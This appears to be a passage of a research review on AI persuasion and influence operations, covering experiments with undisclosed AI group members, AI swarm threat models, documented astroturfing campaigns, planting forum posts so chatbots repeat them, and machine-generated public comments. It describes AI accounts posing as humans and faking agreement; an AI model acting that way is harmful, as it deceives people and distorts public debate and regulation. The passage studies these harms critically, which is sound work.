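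The best evidence against a large effect of invented testimony comes from the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which plain facts persuaded people more than other strategies, including storytelling, where the model was to share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative. However, the researchers warn that such strategies may work less well when an AI uses them, for instance because people see AI as less empathetic. An AI posing as a person would not have that disadvantage, so the ranking of strategies may not hold for undisclosed AI participants.

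Concealment also helps an AI account reach people. Participants in a paid study read the message or hold the conversation even when it is labeled as AI, but forum users can scroll past a labeled account, and moderators can remove it. If r/changemyview's moderators had refused to admit a declared AI, it could not have persuaded anyone there, however good its arguments were. The declared fact-checking account on YouTube met a milder form of this resistance.

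How well disclosure protects people therefore depends on when it comes. A label that people see before they start reading lets them decline to read, and it seems to protect them much more than one they discover halfway through an argument. Experiments that pay participants to continue cannot measure how many people would decline.

### Hidden members in small groups

An AI in a group can also influence how people treat one another, even if no one adopts its opinion. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, with 905 people in 572 groups of three. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AI members. The groups had ten minutes of text chat to rank items for surviving a winter plane crash, discuss whom a self-driving car should protect, or invent a film plot.

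The researchers did not tell participants that any member might be an AI until a debriefing at the end. Every member, human or AI, appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. Each AI checked the chat roughly every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting each time. It was instructed to write casually, make occasional small mistakes and never reveal that it was an AI. Supportive AIs encouraged others and looked for agreement, while contrarian AIs questioned assumptions and disagreed.

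The main outcomes were psychological safety and discussion quality. Participants completed a questionnaire rating psychological safety, which is the sense that one can speak up, take a risk or admit a mistake in a group without suffering for it. Two researchers who didn't know which groups contained an AI scored the chats for quality.

In groups of two people and one contrarian AI, psychological safety was 0.67 standard deviations lower than in all-human groups, and discussion quality was 0.86 lower. Two contrarian AIs lowered psychological safety by 0.88 for the one person grouped with them. One supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 without a detectable change in safety. But people who had shared a group with one contrarian AI improved their own rankings on the survival task by almost 0.9 standard deviations more than people from all-human groups did.

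*Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) found much the same social harm among 224 university students in 97 groups of three. Contrarian AIs, again undisclosed, lowered psychological safety and satisfaction with the teamwork, and did not improve the students' creative work. The two studies share some researchers and use the same film-plot task, so this is a useful but not fully independent replication.

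These effects are large for ten minutes of chat, but they need qualification. In 266 of the 572 groups, one person was talking to two AIs, so these were hardly human groups that an AI had joined. Raters also scored the quality of the whole transcript. If they gave credit for the AI's messages, a supportive AI could have raised the score without improving what the humans wrote. The safety ratings avoid this problem because the human participants gave them.

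More importantly, Yan and colleagues had no groups in which people knew that a member was an AI, so the study doesn't show how much of an AI member's effect comes from concealment. A contrarian that was declared to be an AI might have done just as much damage, or people might have dismissed it as a badly configured program. The researchers also didn't plant a human contrarian for comparison. They measured the effect of adding a persistently supportive or critical member whom nobody had identified as an AI, which matters in practice because an operator can add such a member to thousands of groups at little cost.

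Yan and colleagues nevertheless argue that disclosure alone is insufficient, because their main effects remained after they accounted for how well each participant could tell AI members from human ones. That evidence is indirect. Participants guessed which members were AI only after the discussion, so members' behaviour could have influenced the guesses, and guessing that Stuart might be an AI differs from knowing it at the outset. Their own tests also indicated that the pattern for psychological safety varied with participants' ability to tell the difference. Groups with a clearly labelled AI member, such as those included in the ArgumentBot study, would provide better evidence for the claim.

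### Agreement on the agents' terms

Yan and colleagues looked at the climate of a discussion and the quality of its results. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks at what a group ends up agreeing on. In its experiment, 24 players, some of them AI agents, described the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. The software paired the players at random in each round. Each player wrote one sentence about the shape, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned more money, so people had a reason to settle on a common description.

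The researchers told participants that their session might include AI agents and that a partner might be a human or an AI. They did not say how many agents there were or which partners were AI. This general warning falls between concealment and disclosure.

The table shows how similar in meaning the players' sentences were in the last round, where 1 is identical. The change for the session with 75% agents was calculated from the reported scores.

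| Share of AI agents | People / agents | Final similarity | Change from the all-human session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 / 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 / 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 / 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 / 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 / 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

A few agents seem to have helped the people agree, a larger minority made agreement harder, and a majority restored it, but around the agents' way of describing the shape. The common description was something like a sitting rabbit with three agents and a list of triangles and squares with 18. The agents had an advantage because they were copies of one model and described the shape in similar ways before anyone had interacted. They also changed their wording less than the people did. When agents made up at least a third of the group, people moved towards the agents' language more than the reverse.

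The agents did not have to argue for their description, because people who wanted a good score drifted towards whatever description was already common, and copies of one model made theirs common by giving similar descriptions. The six people in the last session agreed with the final description less than the people in the session with three agents did, even though the two groups had converged about equally well.

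Judging by the numbers of participants, Chen and colleagues ran one session for each share of agents. Their significance tests treat the players as independent, but players in one session influence one another, and a different group might by chance have settled on a good description sooner. The dip at one third has some further support from two more sessions with that share, in which the researchers told the agents to be more accommodating or more stubborn. Both also ended in weak agreement, though a session with a smaller, less consistent model did not, and reached 0.725. The other shares have only one session each, so the exact percentages at which agents help or hinder may not hold for other groups.

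Chen and colleagues report that agents making up a third of the group contributed 60.7% of the final words, but this score adjusts for group size, so 50% would mean that an agent and a person contributed equally. At 60.7%, each agent had roughly one and a half times as much influence over the vocabulary as each person, which is notable but far from dominant.

The study contains some evidence on concealment. After the game, participants looked at nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner was human, and rated on a five-point scale how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. They were about half a point less willing when they thought the partner was an AI, after adjusting for how similar the descriptions were. Chen and colleagues conclude that systems that hide an agent's identity suppress a protective human tendency.

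That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the data don't establish it. Nobody assigned the guesses at random, so an unappealing description may have made people suspect an AI. The ratings also record only what people said they would adopt. The reluctance reversed in the session where agents were the majority, though that result comes from six people.

### Simulated crowds

Experiments with hundreds of people over weeks are expensive, and they are hard to justify ethically if the AI is hidden, so some researchers simulate the people too. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) filled an artificial forum with 200 language-model agents, each imitating the views of a real Reddit user. They then added 80 agents that always argued against the majority and ran the discussion for 50 rounds.

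Opposition to capitalism among the simulated users rose by 33.2 percentage points compared with a run without the added agents. Opposition to abortion rose by 12.5 points, and opposition to feminism by 0.5. More agents and more frequent posting produced larger shifts. When the researchers withdrew the agents after ten rounds, opinion mostly returned to where it would have been without them, but when they withdrew them after 30 rounds, some of the shift remained.

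This is much weaker evidence than the group experiments because no person's opinion changed. The results show how language models respond when other language models contradict them, and they apply to people only if people respond the same way. He and colleagues checked that their simulated users could reproduce the Reddit users' stances and roughly how those stances had evolved, but this tested imitation in ordinary discussions, not whether the simulated users would react to a coordinated campaign as people would.

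The results are also hard to reconcile. He and colleagues conclude that agents have no effect below a ratio of about one to 20 users. But in another of their simulations, a single agent among 50 users raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9% once everyone could see its posts, a bigger change than 80 agents produced among 200 users on abortion. Visibility may explain the difference, but if it does, the supposed threshold is a product of the simulation's settings. Simulations like this can suggest what to test, such as whether an early withdrawal leaves a lasting trace. They can't show how much opinions on a real forum would shift, and this study did not vary whether users knew about the agents.

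### From paid strangers to lasting communities

All of the experiments with people used short tasks, and the participants had mostly never met. This affects the results in both directions.

Attention is the most obvious difference. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues stayed for seven exchanges on average, although two were enough to earn the fee, so the conversations held some interest for them. But they had set aside time for a survey, and the researchers doubt that many people would voluntarily sustain long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI elsewhere. On most forums, people read only a few sentences from an account, so its effect may be closer to that of a single message. r/changemyview, where posters ask to be challenged, is an exception.

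The AI members also made up an unusually large part of each group. Over ten minutes, one contrarian in a group of three is much harder to ignore than one among thousands of forum users. But a single thread may have only a few active participants, and an operator can choose which threads to enter.

Members of an established community know from shared history who gives good advice and what behaviour is normal, which should make them harder to unsettle than the strangers in these experiments. But an AI account that stays for months can build a reputation of its own, and its persona might then matter far more than a one-word label does in a nine-minute conversation. None of these studies followed a group beyond a single session, so none measured this. If Ballot and colleagues are right that the source matters more on personal subjects, a false human identity would add the most influence in communities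 built around illness or bereavement.

Payment distorts the shape-description game in particular, because Chen and colleagues paid people to match each other, and participants had nothing to lose by switching from describing a shape as a rabbit to describing it as triangles. People who care about a question will often tolerate disagreement, and a community can go on for years without consensus. The tendency to adopt a common wording may extend to harmless conventions such as slang or the names of things, but there is less reason to expect it to settle a moral or political argument.

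People's beliefs can also change more than what they say in public. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 had raised belief in the conspiracy theories by more than 20 points, but the share of people who would publish a post in favour rose by less than nine points, too little to rule out chance. If forum users behave similarly, a hidden AI could change many readers' minds without moderators seeing much change in the posts.

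Finally, a laboratory study ends with a debriefing. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, every misled participant received a correction within minutes, and it undid the effect. On a forum, a hidden AI may be exposed months later, as happened on r/changemyview, or never. Even if it is exposed, many of the people who read its comments will have moved on by then without learning that an AI wrote them.

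## Campaigns that use many AI accounts to imitate public agreement

An operator with one AI account influences people mainly through what that account writes, but an operator with hundreds can also make an opinion look common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single operator in Kenya who used the company's model, Claude, to write political tweets in batches of 50. The operator's instructions asked for posts that looked like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same method to advertise shops.

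### Astroturfing, coordinated accounts and swarms

The Kenyan tweets are an example of astroturfing, which means making a campaign run by one interest look like the independent opinion of many people. A company that secretly pays people to write to a newspaper is astroturfing too. A language model reduces the work, but the Kenyan tweets would have been just as deceptive if the operator had typed all 50 by hand, because the main lie is about how many people hold the view.

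Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is when accounts work together while hiding who runs them. They may aim to do something other than fake agreement, such as harass a journalist or get a critic suspended. Researchers usually look for accounts that behave more alike than chance would explain. *TeleTwin* (2026) lists signs they use, such as shared content, shared hashtags and nearly simultaneous posts. But people also act alike without an operator, as the Reddit users did when they posted mushroom emojis en masse. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) gives memes and viral trends as further examples.

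An AI swarm is one possible way of running such accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keep lasting identities and memories,
2. work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content,
3. adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses,
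4. need very little human oversight, and
5. can operate on several platforms.

In an older bot network, the operator writes a message and a script posts copies of it from many accounts. The copies make the message look popular, so the platform's ranking software shows it to more people. These accounts can't hold a conversation, and they are easy to detect because they are so similar. Accounts in an AI swarm would each word the message differently, using the slang of the community they had joined. They would remember earlier conversations and drop arguments that were poorly received. Someone who challenged one account might get a reply from it, then see another account in the swarm pose as a stranger and agree with the reply.

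Much of the paper is a forecast, but Schroeder and colleagues report some things as already happening. Language models have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has also duplicated articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently to get the text into the training data of language models. The forecast is that one adversary could use a swarm to run thousands of personas, test millions of variations of a message and stay in a community long enough to change how its members talk. They call the resulting harms to democracy "conditional claims" and say the harms depend partly on how platforms rank content and make money.

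The forecast had not clearly come true by October 2026. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They also proposed a scale with four levels for comparing campaigns:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | People run the campaign and use a model to write, translate or vary messages |
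| Coordinated personas | Many accounts have distinct identities, but people still largely direct them |
| Adaptive campaign | Agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision |
| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change the campaign's intermediate goals and divide up the work themselves |

On this scale the Kenyan operation belongs at the bottom, since a person chose the message and ordered each batch.

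### Campaigns on record

Researchers discovered an early AI network because its operator carelessly let it post ChatGPT's refusals, which at the time often began with a phrase like "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 76 were probably people sharing ChatGPT's output. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which led the researchers to a network of 1,140 accounts.

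The accounts posted stolen selfies, replied to one another and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They had an average of 74 followers each, about 14 of them other accounts in the network. Yang and Menczer inferred from the stray refusals that ChatGPT had written the posts. The numbers in the paper imply that all 1,140 accounts had posted the phrase at least once, so the count leaves out any account in the network that never did.

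Most of the later evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. They can read an operator's prompts, which are much better evidence of AI authorship than the style of a post, but they can't directly see what the operator does with the text elsewhere. To judge reach, OpenAI and Anthropic search for the posts online and rate each campaign on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six, with Category Four for content that has reached mainstream media. A high rating doesn't show that anyone believed the content.

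The table below covers campaigns that used accounts posing as independent users. It includes the botnet and draws on the September 2026 Anthropic report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) and three 2026 reports from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*. The table lists the operators as the companies identified them.

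| Source | Campaign | Operator | Accounts and platforms | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Menczer, 2023 | Cryptocurrency promotion | Unknown | 1,140 on Twitter | 74 followers per account |
| Anthropic, April 2025 | Political messages for clients in several countries | A commercial service | Over 100 on X and Facebook | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing went viral |
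| OpenAI, February 2026 | Defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina | Users in several countries, one of them for hire in Pakistan | No count; Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and news sites | Under ten reactions to a typical Facebook post; low Category Four |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Pro-Russian comments | Users linked to Rybar, a Russian media network | No total; X and Telegram | 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet in one batch; high Category Three |
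| OpenAI, February 2026 | "Cyber special operations" against critics of China | Chinese law enforcement | Thousands, on over 300 foreign platforms | Over 300 shares or comments for fewer than 150 of 50,000 posts |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Criticism of US data centres and tariffs | Two groups of users in China | No count; X | Little or no engagement; Category One |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Promotion of the "International Burke Institute" | Users in Russia | No count; X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram | Few views per post; low Category Three |
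| Anthropic, September 2026 | Fake local news for clients | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | About 70 news accounts and 250 commenters on X | Little engagement; Category Two |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Election manipulation in Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company | About 1,000 on X | No sign of real uptake; Category Two |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | An operator linked to UAE officials | About 300 on several platforms | Category Three; no confirmed effect on policy |
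| Anthropic, September 2026 | Pro-government tweets in Kenya | One unidentified operator | No count; X | No real audience found; Category One |

This list is incomplete. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases of misuse, some of which are covert influence operations.

Some of the figures make the campaigns look more influential than the evidence shows. The "tens of thousands" in Anthropic's 2025 case are real accounts that the operation engaged with, for example by commenting on their posts. The figure doesn't show how many of those people answered or noticed. The Rudnev campaign's Category Four rating is based on articles that regional news sites in Argentina published, not on the fake comments. Most of those comments appeared under articles that the operation itself had produced.

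In the Burke Institute campaign, AI accounts played a small part in a larger deception. The institute presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among them, and published an index of national "sovereignty" that portrayed Russia favourably. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting its articles and told it to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. Some posts appeared under the institute's name, and others came from accounts that looked like everyday users but did little except share its articles. ChatGPT had not written the articles. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Typical posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

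### Where AI authorship is certain

The evidence that an AI wrote the posts varies a lot between these cases. It is strongest where a company can match its own model's output to text online, as OpenAI did for the Rybar comments. For example, one prompt produced seven tweets, six of which appeared on six different X accounts.

Anthropic shows that Claude wrote and rewrote the French agency's news articles. The 250 commenting accounts appeared at the same time as the websites, and many had AI-generated profile photos, but this evidence doesn't establish who wrote the comments. In the Malaysian case, Claude helped build the software that managed the accounts. Much of those accounts' work was inflating views and likes, which required no writing.

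AI authorship is only suspected in the Chinese police campaign. A ChatGPT user involved in the campaign asked the model to help plan an online attack on the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, and it refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the attack had gone ahead anyway. The posts OpenAI then found online did not appear to come from its models. Other reports from this user mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and run privately, but nobody has linked specific posts to them.

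One operation in these reports used a single account to impersonate a real activist. Operators whom Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, had an AI agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and copy his style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know about the impersonation. An astroturfing campaign could use the same technique to give each account in a fake crowd a convincing history.

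### How close these campaigns come to a swarm

Several of the five properties have already appeared in real operations. The Iranian opposition group's agents kept memory files with banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. The Rybar batch had one aim and varied wording, and the Burke Institute campaign ran on five platforms.

The 2025 influence service comes closest to a swarm. Its operator gave each account a persona with its own political leanings, and Claude, instead of a person, decided whether that persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. But Anthropic does not describe the accounts adapting based on what had worked, which would put the service somewhere between coordinated personas and an adaptive campaign.

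Real-time adaptation is the least documented property. The Malaysian platform tracked likes and views, and one of the Chinese groups behind the data-centre posts planned repeated tests of topics, formats and audiences. In both cases, people rather than AI may have been making the changes. A program in Bangladesh that produced false news videos for YouTube needed little supervision, but it followed a fixed routine, with uploads scheduled a month ahead.

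These operations also left signs of coordination that a swarm is meant to avoid. The French agency's supposedly independent websites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, and accounts in the UAE campaign posted near-identical graphics under one hashtag on the same day. The Chinese user's reports describe 300 human operators in one province alone, so automation had not replaced the staff.

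*Agentic Influence Campaigns* reproduces a test with a similar result from Anthropic's documentation of its Mythos Preview model. The model still needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage a network of personas effectively by itself. It was an early model of its line, so the result may already be out of date. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations in the near term, with AI supplying volume, translation and variety, and people supplying local knowledge, judgement and accounts that others already trust.

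### Planting opinions for chatbots to repeat

Chatbots quote online forums, which gives companies a newer reason to fake agreement there. Many people trust Reddit for product advice because its users seem to have nothing to sell. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have deals to draw on its forums. According to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), company executives and outside studies rank Reddit among chatbots' most common sources. A planted recommendation can reach people through a chatbot's summary of what users think, even if they have never visited Reddit. Those readers can't check the poster's history or see whether others objected.

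Marketers call the practice answer engine optimisation. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, sellers of peptides and hormone replacement therapy had been spamming it for this purpose. In May 2026 the moderators announced a ban on new posts about both subjects. The ban kept out the marketers, but it also stopped genuine users from starting discussions of a topic that had become very popular there.

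Moderators see patterns across many posts, including ones they remove, so their account deserves weight, but they usually can't see who paid for a post. They complained about the marketing and, as an additional problem, a flood of AI use on the forum. Their account is evidence of both commercial seeding and AI-written posts, but it doesn't show that the planted posts were written by AI.

Koebler has also covered research in which a 13-word snippet on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could fairly consistently make AI agents repeat spam or scams. If that holds for ordinary product questions, a seller could mislead chatbots with a few well-placed comments, a task that once required many accounts.

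Vendors openly sell planted comments. Vijeh collected their advertisements in September 2026 for *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*. REDCmts sells one Reddit comment for $9.99 and a hundred for $699.99, posted from what it calls "real, aged accounts". Soar prepares its accounts for weeks before using them to mention a brand. Bazzly offers automated replies to every post whose author seems to be shopping. This is the clearest sign of automation in this market, although an advertisement doesn't show how well the service works.

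Vijeh, who runs a website for knife collectors, then looked for signs of paid posting in 51,129 comments from six knife forums. He scored 987 regular commenters on how often they named brands and how consistently they named the same one. The 49 accounts in the top 5% wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions in threads where someone was asking what to buy. He estimated the share expected by chance at 7.9% by shuffling the commenters' names among the mentions 1,000 times. The difference is about 50 mentions out of 1,471. For one brand, the accounts wrote 31% of the mentions, compared with an expected 8%, though when one brand stands out among many, some of the gap is usually due to chance.

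Vijeh had expected paid accounts to be new, with little history outside the knife forums. The suspicious accounts were typically 4.5 years old and had posted in 66 different forums, much like a comparison group. This is consistent with both devoted fans and the aged accounts that vendors advertise. Vijeh says the data show that recommendations are concentrated, but not why. He did not test whether an AI had written any of the recommendations.

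According to Bloomberg, by July 2026 Reddit was using its own AI against this kind of marketing but still relied heavily on its users to remove content that breaks its rules. Reddit has a strong commercial reason to succeed, because its forums are worth less to AI developers if the opinions in them are advertisements.

### Reach and effect

There are good reasons to doubt that false crowds have much influence. The best-known example is the Russian Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign around the 2016 US election. Eady and colleagues (2023), cited by Schroeder and colleagues, found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The recent AI campaigns look no more successful. Anthropic found that most of the content from its nine cases drew little or no real engagement, and that state media such as radio and television gave the widest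 reach. In the Chinese user's own tally, at most 0.3% of posts got more than 300 shares or comments.

The six Rybar tweets, all generated from one prompt, suggest why. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827. The tweets differed in wording, so this was not a controlled experiment, but OpenAI reasonably concludes that the size of the audience mattered more than the use of AI.

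Schroeder and colleagues reply that the 2016 campaign was limited by what human staff could write, pay for and revise, and that AI removes those limits. They are partly right about cost, since writing is now almost free and one person can produce what once took an office. But REDCmts still charges about $7 per comment in bulk, far more than it costs to generate one with a model, so buyers are presumably paying mostly for established accounts and for getting comments past moderators. In the later paper, they caution that cheap text does not establish the cost of a complete campaign.

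Adaptation would matter more, because an account that learned what people responded to could attract followers instead of buying them, which would also ease the shortage of audiences. This is still mostly a prediction.

Another objection, which has some force, is that the public hears only about failures. Anthropic often catches operations while they are still producing material, and it banned several before they could build an audience, so their low reach doesn't show that they would have failed. Neither company can see operators who run a downloaded model on their own machines. Yang and Menczer found the botnet they studied only because it posted error messages.

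But missing evidence doesn't show that these campaigns succeed. Campaigns that reach millions of people also attract the attention of journalists, researchers and rival governments, so the biggest successes should be easier to find than the failures. Anthropic says it chose to publish its most notable and novel cases, and even these mostly reached few people.

Small, long-running operations are harder to rule out. The 2025 influence service promoted moderate views over a long period and did not try to go viral. The Zurich researchers' accounts won deltas on r/changemyview for months before anyone there knew about them. This shows that AI accounts can persuade people in one community without attracting the attention that a mass campaign would, though it is not an example of false consensus because the accounts weren't used to feign agreement with one another.

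Reach is also a poor measure of harm when the target is one person, because posts can hurt that person even if hardly anyone sees them. The Chinese user's reports describe operators provoking a dissident named Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but it found that X had restricted his account and that impostors with his name and picture filled the search results.

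Operators' own figures are weak evidence of how much these campaigns achieve. The Malaysian platform's dashboard credited the platform with millions of likes and views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the number, and a company selling influence has a strong incentive to inflate it. OpenAI thought the Rudnev campaign seemed designed more to create the appearance of engagement than to produce real engagement, and that appearance may be enough to satisfy a paying client. Social media platforms have better records, including which accounts they removed and who saw the posts. Researchers with access to those records could compare the later opinions of people who saw a campaign with those of similar people who did not. None of the company reports from 2025 and 2026 makes that comparison.

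## AI-generated comments sent to public agencies

To have much effect, a campaign aimed at a regulator needs far fewer readers than one on social media, because a small number of officials make the decision and the law often requires them to consider public comments.

### What a comment is for

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules. An agency publishes a proposal, and the people it affects can then submit "written data, views, or arguments", normally for at least 30 days. The agency must consider the relevant comments and explain its final decision in light of them, but no single comment obliges it to act. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* traces the reasoning for public comment to a 1941 report by Attorney General Frank Murphy, who wrote that an agency's knowledge "is rarely complete". Many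 state and local bodies take comments under their own rules.

A comment can give an agency information, such as a cost it has overlooked or an error in its figures. Officials can check such points, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote them. A comment can also be evidence that a member of the public holds a view, but only if that person exists and holds it. An account of personal experience gives the agency information, but, like testimony in a forum, it is useful only if somebody really had the experience.

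According to Brookings' *Democratizing and technocratizing the notice and comment process*, Congress never made clear whether agencies should weigh public opinion or only look for information in comments. Jensen's *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that rulemakers at six federal agencies said comments "are not votes" and that they mostly ignore mass-produced ones as duplicative or insubstantial. But Jensen also heard that political appointees and elected officials want to know the number of comments, which gives someone generating them with AI a reason to inflate it.

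### Net neutrality and Idaho Medicaid

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all content alike. It received 22 million comments, about 18 million of them fake, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). One college student sent millions of the fake comments. Broadband companies had hired marketing firms known as lead generators, which submitted more than 8 million, often under the names of real people, some of them dead. Schneier on Security's *AIs and Fake Comments* reports that three of these firms later agreed to pay nearly $4 million.

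Almost none of this needed AI, because the software filled in templates with interchangeable phrases. Weiss shows how a sentence with eight slots and three options for each produces 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. The versions share the same structure, so researchers could identify them afterwards.

Max Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate, wanted to know what would happen if bot comments did not share a template. He had seen how much effort advocacy groups put into gathering good comments, and he told the Harvard Gazette, in *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), that he wanted agencies to understand the possible consequences of their policies. He targeted Idaho's 2019 proposal to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

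Weiss took the smallest version of GPT-2, a predecessor of the model behind thegentlemetre, and trained it further on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 other states. The model produced 179,034 comments. He read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant. A program submitted these through the federal website over four days, with random pauses. The site stopped accepting connections from his internet address after 897 comments, so he sent the other 104 through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. His comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 the agency received. Some gave substantial reasons, and some were written in the voices of invented people, including a social worker with 35 years' experience.

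Weiss also asked 108 online workers to distinguish his machine-generated comments from human ones. All had passed a screening test with more obvious examples, but they classified only 49.63% of the comments correctly, no better than guessing. They recognised 31% of the machine-generated comments and 67% of the human ones, tending to answer "human". The machine-generated comments were somewhat harder to detect because Weiss had discarded the weaker half of them and the workers spent only about 13 seconds on each comment. The result suggests that an official skimming many comments would miss the machine-generated ones, though a more careful reader might have done better. Language models have improved greatly since then.

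To make the test easy to undo, Weiss ended each comment with one of ten short tags. On the first working day after the comment period closed, he told the agency what he had done, listed every submission and withdrew them all, so the agency could decide on the proposal without them.

### The South Coast air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules meant to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric models. The rules would have set manufacturers a target of 30% electric sales in 2027, rising to 90% by 2036, and charged them fees on gas appliances. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, whereas an item on the board's agenda usually draws fewer than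 ten comments. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

The emails came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C. that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described the campaign proudly in a sponsored Campaigns & Elections interview, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. CiviClick approached more than half a million people from its database and guaranteed its results in advance. When the district amended the rules midway, CiviClick ran a second round that brought in three times as many emails as the first. Klink said he had needed "real emails from real voters", and neither man mentioned AI in the interview.

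District staff had doubts about the emails. One thanked the executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several others came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, according to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more people, who all said they had sent nothing.

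Five replies are far too few to estimate what share of people knew nothing of their letter. Even if the replies were a random sample, the share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% would mean some 3,000 emails. The sample probably wasn't random. Someone who discovers a misuse of their name has more reason to answer, but many people will have taken the district's message for a scam. Someone who filled out an online form in a few seconds may also have forgotten it by the time the district asked.

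The evidence that the campaign used AI is weaker still. Clevinger told both the Los Angeles Times and Canary Media that CiviClick had not used AI tools in it, although he confirmed that the company offers clients AI for personalising messages. CiviClick also denies sending any email without consent. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial about AI. CiviClick has an interest in denying it, but nobody has produced a prompt, a record or a witness to show that the campaign used AI. Clevinger boasted of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" in place of form letters, but either a language model or a template with enough blanks would make those easy to write.

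Press coverage has often gone further than the evidence. Government Technology republished a Los Angeles Times investigation under the title *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but the article states that it is "not clear how AI was deployed". By June 2026 the air district had examined the emails' language patterns and metadata and still had not concluded that AI wrote them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

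The emails' effect on the result is also uncertain. Klink said in an advertisement for CiviClick that the company's work "made the ultimate difference". Unnamed agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Evan George of UCLA, who watched the meeting, recalls in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* that many board members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. One member said that some constituents were ready to run him out of town.

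But the board was also under a lot of other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had warned of a lawsuit, and many of the roughly 250 people who attended the meeting objected to the cost. The emails could have made a difference, since one changed vote would have produced a tie, but nothing shows that they did.

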